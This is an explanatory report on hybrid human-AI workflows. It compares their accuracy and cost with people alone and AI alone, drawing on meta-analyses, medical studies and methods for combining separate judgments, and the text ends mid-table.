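# Hybrid human–AI workflows: performance and cost compared with humans or AI alone

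## What a hybrid workflow is and what it has to beat

A hybrid workflow is a procedure in which both a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) model contribute to the final output of a task. Examples include a radiologist weighing a model's reading of a scan against her own, a programmer correcting code that a model wrote, and a help desk where software answers routine messages and staff handle the rest. Employers set up these workflows hoping for better or cheaper work than people or AI would produce alone. Whether they get it depends a good deal on what they compare the result with.

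A hybrid workflow has two natural baselines. The human-alone baseline is the results and costs when people do all the work, and the AI-alone baseline is the results and costs when AI does all of it, with no human check. A fair test uses the same tasks and scoring for all three, which is not always possible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that some tasks may be infeasible for a person or a model alone but feasible for the two together. Such tasks have no meaningful baseline score to beat.

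### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success. Augmentation means that the hybrid does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it also does better than the AI alone. The success rates below are invented.

| Example | Human alone | AI alone | Hybrid | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 76% | Yes | No |
| B | 70% | 80% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
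| C | 80% | 70% | 76% | No | No |

In example A, a firm that compares the hybrid only with its unaided staff sees a gain of six points and may well buy the system, although letting the AI do the job alone would have gained ten. In example C, the hybrid does better than the AI but worse than the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls an improvement on the AI "AI augmentation" and defines synergy as AI augmentation and human augmentation together.

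Adding a person to a better model can make the result worse. Suppose example A consists of 100 yes-or-no questions. The person and the model are both right on 60 of them and both wrong on 10. Only the person is right on 10, and only the model is right on 20. The person sees the model's answer before deciding and changes nothing where the two agree, so the final score depends on the 30 questions where they disagree. A person who ignored the model would get 10 of the 30 right, for a total of 70, and one who always copied it would get 20, for a total of 80. A person who sometimes follows the model and sometimes overrules it might get 16, for a total of 76. Augmentation requires getting more than 10 of the 30 right. Synergy requires more than 20, so the person has to tell good advice from bad well enough to do better than always copying the model.

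Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give synergy a formal definition under the name complementary team performance. They score each decision with a loss, a number that is zero for a perfect answer and larger for a worse one, and average the losses over all cases. A team achieves complementary team performance when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

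or in words, when the team's average loss is strictly below the smaller of the human and AI losses. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is just the error rate. Example B qualifies because 15% is below 20%.

A team can have room for synergy without achieving it. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 hypothetical decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The team could avoid 8 of the AI's 13 errors if it always recognised when the person had the right answer. It could avoid the other 5 only if the two worked out an answer that neither had at the start. The team fixes 3 of the 8 and 3 of the 5, but gets 2 decisions wrong that the AI alone got right. It ends with 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone, so it achieves synergy.

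It is also wrong more than a third of the time. Synergy is a relative standard, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate model can meet it by performing less badly together than either does alone, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, comparing the team on every case with whichever party did better on that case. For the 25 decisions, the team would have to beat 5 errors instead of 13, and a team that only chose between the two existing answers could at best equal that. This benchmark is useful for seeing how much a pair could improve. It seems too strict as a test of whether to adopt a hybrid, because the available alternatives are the person alone and the model alone, and no available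 procedure always identifies which of them is right.

Augmentation is still a reasonable goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept unaided people as the relevant baseline in those settings. Elsewhere, beating unaided people leaves open whether the combination also beats AI alone, especially since the combinations they reviewed did not, on average, achieve synergy.

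### Four ways to share a task

In pooling, the person and the model judge the same case separately, and the workflow then combines their judgments. A formula can combine them, for instance by averaging two price estimates or using the more confident party's answer. Alternatively, the person can look at the model's answer before settling on a final one. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyse rules that use only the two answers and the confidence attached to each. Pooling saves little labour, since a person still judges every case, but it can improve accuracy, provided the person and the model make different mistakes.

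Routing uses a rule to assign each case to either a person or an AI. For example, a model might review every insurance claim, settle those where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a clerk. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a logic of delegation, because only one of the two produces the final judgment on any case. Routing can cut costs sharply because people spend time only on the cases that reach them. Its weakness is that when the rule sends a case to the wrong party, the other cannot correct the mistake.

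When a person reviews AI drafts, the model first writes a complete translation, contract or piece of code. The person then accepts it, repairs it, or discards it and does the task from scratch. This arrangement is worthwhile when checking a draft is much quicker than doing the task. A rejected draft adds the cost of drafting and checking to the cost of the full human job, and a faulty draft that the reviewer accepts goes out with its errors.

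A person and a model can also interact within one task, exchanging questions, partial results and objections until they reach an answer, which may be one that neither would have proposed alone. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant cancer and a model that detects no cancer. Once the radiologist learns which regions of the image drove the model's result, or the model receives the patient's history, they may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign one. Guo and colleagues leave this kind of deliberation out of their theory because two parties' separate answers do not reveal what they could work out together.

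Workplaces mix these arrangements. The help desk that routes difficult messages to staff may also have staff review a sample of the replies the software drafted.

### What counts as better

So far "better" has meant a higher success rate. An employer might care more about the cost of the work, or about the total cost including errors, and the best workflow can depend on which of these they choose. Suppose that people alone succeed on 70% of tasks at $30 a task, AI alone on 80% at $1, and a hybrid on 85% at $12. The hybrid has the highest success rate, but AI alone has the lowest cost per task. If each failure costs another $50, the average total per task is $11 for AI, $19.50 for the hybrid and $45 for people. If each failure costs $500 and the success rates stay the same, the totals are $101, $87 and $180, so the hybrid is the cheapest.

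A hybrid can also be the cheapest option overall when it is no more accurate than the better of people or AI alone. Suppose people alone succeed on 90% of tasks at $30 per task, AI alone on 60% at $1, and the hybrid on 90% at $15, and each failure costs another $200. The average total cost per task is then $35 for the hybrid, $50 for people and $81 for AI.

Ferrario and colleagues object to complementary team performance partly because it shows that a team beat both baselines, but not by how much or what the collaboration cost. They propose a net gain, which is the team's reduction in loss compared with the better baseline, minus the cost of the interaction multiplied by an exchange rate. The institution using the workflow has to set that rate by deciding how much accuracy must improve to justify an hour of staff time or a dollar. Net gain is an improvement, but it applies only to teams that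 already beat both baselines on accuracy, so it excludes a hybrid that matches people's accuracy at half the cost.

### Inference cost, AI agents and time horizons

Inference means running a trained model to get an output, and inference cost is the money spent doing so, including on failed attempts and retries. Providers commonly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so longer tasks cost more. If each attempt costs $2 and three fail before a fourth works, the inference cost of that result is $8.

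An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It might run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, builds the agents for its tests by combining a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of actions and responses. Each step runs the model again, which adds to the inference cost. An agent may also produce a whole body of work for a reviewer to check, rather than the paragraph a chatbot would return.

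METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task an agent can handle, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take, then runs each agent several times on every task. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

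METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the time an agent can work unattended, as people often assume, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve. Because the labour is serial, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

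For hybrid workflows, a time horizon is best read as a rough measure of the AI-alone baseline. A model that succeeds half the time is of little use unless someone can spot its failures. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR times are new to each problem, so an employee who already knows the project would be faster and set a tougher human baseline. The figures also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure as they improve, so an old experiment may badly understate what AI alone would now achieve.

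### Complementing or replacing labour

The choice of baseline matters to economics because it bears on whether AI complements or replaces labour in a task. If a hybrid has synergy, removing the person makes the work worse, so the employer has a reason to keep paying for both. If it has augmentation without synergy, the AI improves the worker's results but would do better alone, which is an argument for automation if only quality is considered.

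*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a simple model of when a person and an AI together stop outperforming the AI alone, even though the person still benefits from the help. Each has information of a certain precision, on top of some background knowledge, and the combination suffers a penalty because the merging is imperfect. In an invented example, the background knowledge and the person's information both have a precision of 1, and the penalty parameter is 0.4. If the AI's precision is also 1, each party alone has a loss of 0.50 and the two together have a loss of 0.42, so they have synergy. If the AI's precision is 3 instead, its own loss falls to 0.25, but the combined loss falls only to about 0.30. The person still gains a lot from the help, but the AI would do better alone. The switch comes at an AI precision of roughly 1.7.

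In this model, if the penalty parameter is below one half, the combination beats the human alone however good the AI becomes. Researchers who compared the combination only with the human alone would therefore see an improvement at every level of AI ability, and would not notice when the AI alone became more accurate than the combination.

None of this carries over directly from tasks to jobs. METR notes that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks and tend to involve dealing with other people, so an employer may automate part of a job and still need a person for the rest.

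The same comparison shows whether human review is worth paying for. The benefit of paying a reviewer is the number of errors they remove minus any they introduce, and the AI-alone baseline shows how many errors there were to remove. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voices on recorded robbery calls with those in suspect interviews. Its certified examiner and its speaker-recognition software are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them is only slightly more accurate than using the better of the two alone. Every extra round of comparison takes up the examiner's scarce time and needs documentation that will withstand cross-examination, while investigations wait and court backlogs grow. The laboratory accepts extra accuracy when it takes little extra time and work, but does not try to maximise it.

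## How often combinations beat the better partner

The broadest evidence on synergy comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 qualified. Those papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several conditions.

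Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality ratings. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a number called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (hybrid's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from one participant to the next. The full formula also corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. A g of zero means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If AI alone gets 80% of cases right, people using it average 77%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is about −0.3.

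On average, the hybrids performed slightly worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07) but a good deal better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74). The shortfall against the better partner is fairly robust, since leaving out any one comparison, experiment or paper kept the average between −0.28 and −0.19.

The gain over unaided people may be overstated, because tests by Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that studies were more likely to be published if the hybrid beat people alone. They found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results. The synergy figure may be slightly too low, however, because when people alone and AI alone perform similarly, taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good the better partner is.

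Although the average synergy effect was negative, the hybrid beat the better partner in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that involved decisions scored by accuracy. Some of those wins will be luck, since the count includes differences too small to be statistically significant. But Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results to real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which makes the standard deviation about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. An employer who knows only the average therefore knows very little about how a particular workflow will perform.

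### When the person is the stronger partner

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the experiments' results varied a lot with which partner was better alone and whether the task involved choosing an answer or creating something.

| Type of comparison | Number | g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
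| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When people were better than the AI, the combination usually outperformed both. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, although it did much better than people alone (g = 0.74). The AI was better in two thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains the negative overall average. An equal split would have given an average close to zero, so the average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose.

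Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time, which was 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

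A rough calculation, which assumes that the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, shows how the 4 points were lost. Out of 100 reviews, both would be right on about 40 and both wrong on about 12, leaving 48 where only one was right. If people kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, a final score of 69 means that they chose correctly in 29 of the 48 disagreements. They would have been right in 33 if they had always followed the AI.

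The same researchers ran a bird-identification task with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. This time people alone scored 81% and the hybrid scored 90%. On the same assumptions, exactly one partner would be right on about 36 of every 100 images, and the hybrid would have been right on 31 of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the AI's answer, since someone can compare a suggested bird species with the markings in the picture but has little to check when judging whether a hotel review is fake. In more than 95% of the hybrids in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the finding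 is weak evidence about workflows in which a formula or the AI makes the final decision.

### Deciding and creating

Decision tasks included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. Creation tasks required an open-ended response, such as a summary of a social media post. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), therefore overstates the result when it reports that hybrids were often better than the best of humans or AI alone at many creative tasks, a claim based on only 34 comparisons.

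Creation tasks might suit hybrids because the person and the AI can each do a different part of the work. Writing a report, for example, takes some knowledge or insight that the person has and a lot of routine text that the AI can supply. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

Results also varied by type of decision. Hybrids did badly on yes-or-no questions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), but where people chose among several categories the average was 0.11, not distinguishable from zero. The poor average for decisions may therefore not apply to a firm that uses AI to sort documents into ten types.

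Many of the researchers hoped that people would use AI advice better if the system showed its confidence or explained its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average. The effect size (g) was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them.

### How far the results carry over

In 312 of the meta-analysis's 370 comparisons, the task was to give a yes-or-no answer or choose among categories. Such tasks are convenient for experiments because they are easy to score, but much office work consists of producing documents, plans and code, and the meta-analysis provides little evidence about those.

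Only three experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance, and their results were mixed. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI was using to assess a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. This hybrid was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model decided which images to classify itself and which to pass to a person, and the combination also beat the better partner. In the third, AI summaries edited by people scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves and 4.7 for unedited AI summaries. The average effect across the three was positive (0.22), but with so few results the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

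The AI systems in these studies are old. Every paper appeared by June 2023, many experiments used simple statistical models, and 65 of the comparisons involved a simulated AI. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues read as a possible sign of progress. But in their data, the hybrids' gain over people alone barely changed between 2020 and 2022, while their results against AI alone improved sharply, so later experiments may have used tasks on which the AI was weaker relative to people. Today's models are much stronger, so AI may now outperform people on more tasks, and hybrids did worst on tasks where the AI was ahead.

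The meta-analysis also measures average performance, so it may miss the value of people who prevent rare, serious errors. A referee who reviewed an early draft covering 25 papers objected that high-stakes users insist on human involvement because they fear such errors (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). An AI that is right more often than a radiologist could still make a few disastrous mistakes that the radiologist would catch. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including for that reason, and recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are. Their pooled data cannot show how often people prevent the serious ones.

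### Feedback and the chance to learn

A person who never finds out whether the AI's advice was right has little chance of learning when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this is partly why hybrids looked so poor. To assess how much opportunity each experiment in the same 74 papers gave people to learn, they recorded whether participants saw the correct answer after making a decision (outcome feedback), whether they could practise, how many cases they judged and over how many sessions. Two members of the team coded every paper independently, and Berger settled their disagreements.

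The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Participants received outcome feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, which supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online, so none followed people who had worked with a system for months.

Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without feedback, and repeated this for the subset in which the AI explained its answers. The figures below compare the hybrid with the better of the two baselines. The 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model.

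| Conditions | Comparisons | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence that feedback by itself is associated with higher synergy is weak. Berger and colleagues put the probability at 84%. In experiments where the AI gave explanations, the probability is 97% and the estimated difference in synergy is large, at 0.60. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

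This may be why explanations had no effect in the original analysis, which averaged over experiments with and without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can't learn which explanations to distrust without seeing the right answers.

It is much harder to conclude that feedback causes synergy. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies with different tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues tried to account for these differences by adding the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, one at a time, and the direction of the effect was the same in all 12 models. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the whole pattern, but several of them together, or something nobody recorded, still could.

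The strongest result, for explanations with feedback, also rests on limited data. Only four of the ten feedback papers tested explanations, and the interval for that result includes zero. Two papers, one on predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other on classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions, account for 48 of the 98 feedback comparisons. The reanalysis is a good reason to run an experiment that varies feedback directly, as Berger and colleagues call for, but not to expect synergy from a hybrid just because its users get feedback.

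Three studies that published their data case by case offer more direct evidence. In these, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Most papers report only an average over all cases, which mixes people's early mistakes with their later performance, so the reanalysis may understate what learning can achieve. But learning to follow a better AI only brings people closer to the AI's score, and to beat it they have to learn where it goes wrong.

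Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. An experimenter knows the right answers, but a hospital may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer, and many employers never check. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers behind the reanalysis, points out that asking another chatbot does not solve this problem, because its answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback. Herzog also warns that people who hand their thinking over to AI may learn less or lose skills they already have.

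### Evidence from medicine

Medical studies report much more favourable results, but most of those reviewed by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* did not test for synergy. Of the 140 studies, published between January 2015 and October 2025, 121 (86%) reported positive results. The review counted faster work and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and its usual baseline was clinicians working alone. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported how the AI did by itself. The 86% is therefore closer to a rate of augmentation, and is consistent with the gain over unaided people that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

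Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies and examined whether clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises their results, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the teams outperformed both less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence.

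The same pattern can appear with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, researchers scored answers to five clinical cases. Physicians averaged 28.97 alone and 33.62 with AI, a 16% improvement, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. The difference between the last two scores could easily be chance, so physicians did better with the AI than without it, but not measurably better than the AI alone. With only five cases, though, the study could not have detected a modest benefit from adding physicians to the AI.

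Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below, based on their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy | Doctor right when overruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
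| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | No | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | No | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | No | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | No | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes | 83% |

Doctors did better with AI than without it in all seven studies, and the combination beat both doctors alone and AI alone in the three where doctors had outperformed the AI. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, the colorectal study was already part of the earlier meta-analysis, and doctors led the AI on spinal X-rays by only 3 decisions out of 288.

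Campagner and colleagues also prove a result that explains the last column. It applies to doctors who keep every answer on which they and the AI agree. These doctors can beat the AI only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. They can beat their own unaided score only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they switch to the AI's answer. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the AI is the more accurate partner, the first condition is enough.

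In the four studies without synergy, the doctors passed the test for switching but failed the one for overruling. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the doctors lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. Across those four studies, doctors kept a wrong answer 1,339 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer only 169 times when the AI was wrong. The doctors may have been reluctant to change their diagnosis because they had committed to it before seeing the AI's.

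## Combining separate judgments

When a person and a model judge the same case separately, merging their answers can beat the better judge because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose that an estate agent and a model both estimate house prices. Neither is consistently too high or too low, but the agent typically misses by $15,000 and the model by $10,000 (these are standard deviations). If a firm takes a weighted average and gives the agent's estimate a weight of w, the variance of the error is

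w²σ_P² + (1 − w)²σ_AI² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Pσ_AI

Here σ_P and σ_AI are the typical errors of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error, simple average | Typical error, best weighted average | Agent's best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,000 | $8,300 | 31% |
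| 0.5 | $10,900 | $9,800 | 14% |
| 0.67 | $11,500 | $10,000 | 0% |

If the agent's and the model's errors are unrelated, even a simple average of their estimates is more accurate than the model alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple average is less accurate than the model, and the firm gains a little only if it gives the agent's estimate a small weight. At 0.67, the ratio of the model's typical error to the agent's, the agent's estimate adds nothing. Research on combining forecasts established long ago that the correlation between judges' errors limits the gain from any method of combining their judgments, as *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) notes.

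A second model might add less than the agent does. If the two models were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging them would give a typical error of about $9,500. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

Separate evidence also matters for yes-or-no decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83%, which may be enough to justify treatment. If both relied on the same misleading test result and always flagged the same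 patients, the chance would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

### How much human and AI errors overlap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the overlap in an image-recognition experiment. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs, giving each category a probability.

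The Bayesian combination method uses photographs with known answers to estimate how each judge scores right and wrong labels and how strongly two judges' scores are correlated. It then calculates the most probable label for a new photograph from both judges' answers. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers.

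In the theory behind the method, adding a second, equally good judge multiplies the squared strength of the signal by 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two judges. This factor is 1.18 at a correlation of 0.7 and 1.43 at 0.4, so a second judge of a different kind, with the lower correlation, adds more than twice as much as one of the same kind.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a person and a classifier together beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The test makes sense for an employer who will pay for two opinions anyway. It differs from this report's test for synergy and is usually harder to pass, because two judges of the same kind also tend to do better than one. The mixed pairs passed only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always help a person as much as a second person would have.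 The theory predicts that a large enough gap in accuracy would make a mixed pair the wrong choice even if human and classifier errors were unrelated.

Those classifiers are old, but newer models also tend to fail together. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images in legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Some of that difference may be noise, since participants' careless mistakes lower the correlation without adding useful information.

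According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes, and the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote. Running more models is cheap, but it helps much less than adding a judge who makes different mistakes.

### Weighing answers by confidence

When a person and a model disagree, a combination rule can use their confidence to choose between their answers. Suppose a model has high confidence in half of its cases and gets 95% of those right and 65% of the rest, for 80% overall. A person also has high confidence in half of the cases and gets 90% of those right and 50% of the rest, for 70% overall. The rule uses the model's answer unless the model has low confidence and the person has high confidence. If the cases in which each has high confidence are unrelated, the combination is right 86% of the time.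 If they are exactly the same cases, the person never overrides the model and accuracy stays at 80%.

Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence helped most on the most distorted photographs. Combining only the labels chosen by a person and a classifier gave the right answer for 63.6% of these photographs. Adding the person's confidence rating raised accuracy to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's scores instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both, and correcting for the categories that each judge tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%.

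*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. It turned each judge's answer into a positive or negative number whose size was the judge's confidence. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then learned a weight for each judge from cases with known answers. The sign of the weighted sum gave the team's answer.

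One study used confidence ratings to combine the judgments of human experts and language models on a benchmark where the judge has to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. Three versions of Llama 2 were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding a human still improved every team of one, two or three models, so the hybrid teams beat both humans alone and models alone. Without the confidence ratings, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

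On the distorted photographs, by contrast, the regression did just as well without confidence ratings. The classifiers gave most of their answers high confidence scores, so the scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking for a confidence rating takes little effort, but it helps only if the judge is right more often when more confident.

Yáñez and colleagues chose test questions on which the models only slightly outperformed people, because they expected that a large gap would keep the combination from beating the models alone. Their result may not hold for much stronger models.

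### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models

The largest of these studies concerns medical diagnosis, which requires naming a disease rather than choosing from a short list. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, most of them still in training. They gave the same cases to five language models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large. Each model ranked its five most probable diagnoses. The physicians gave one diagnosis or a ranked list without seeing the models' answers.

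Zöller and colleagues first matched each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a judge's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They multiplied the points by a weight based on the judge's past accuracy, added them up across judges, and ranked the diagnoses by their totals. They used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had judged only a few cases.

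With this scoring, an answer can win even if no judge ranked it first. Suppose a doctor ranks pneumonia first, one model ranks asthma first and another ranks heart failure first, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1. Wrong answers tend to be spread over many diseases, so the correct diagnosis can win with modest support from several judges.

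One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. Adding a physician improved each of the five models, even though four were more accurate than the average physician. It also improved the group of all five models, which alone outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and even the worst model generally helped a little.

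Physicians and models tended to make different errors, which explains much of this. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician listed it, usually first. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were.

Adding doctors raises the cost per case, however. Suppose a doctor takes six minutes per case at $150 an hour, or $15, and running all five models costs less than a dollar. If one doctor and the models are right on 60% of cases, and five doctors and the models on 66%, the four extra doctors cost $60 per case, or $1,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. These accuracies are invented, but in the study's physician-only groups each additional doctor did improve accuracy less than the one before. Zöller and colleagues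 suggest asking for another doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or has low confidence. If 40% of cases needed a second opinion, these would add an average of $6 per case instead of $15.

Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains are probably an upper bound for clinical practice. Editors selected the cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out both very common and very rare problems. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding a physician improved the best model least, so the gain with a current system is probably smaller.

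### Double-counting shared evidence

In those studies, a formula combined the answers. At work, the person usually combines them mentally, and may treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both the person and the AI relied on the same evidence. Researchers call this correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calculates its cost when the task is to estimate a quantity. Both parties draw on a common pool of small pieces of evidence, or cues. The precision of their information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so more cues mean higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of the background knowledge, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be their sum. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then

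- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person using AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

If no cues overlapped, the team's loss would be 1/T. The other term is the extra loss from overlap, which arises partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared cues twice.

Suppose τ₀ is 1, τ_H is 2 and τ_A is 4. The person alone has a loss of 0.333 and the AI alone has a loss of 0.200. The table compares a person who ignores the overlap with one who accounts for it perfectly.

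| Overlap (λ) | Loss if the person ignores overlap | Loss if the person allows for it |
|---|---|---|
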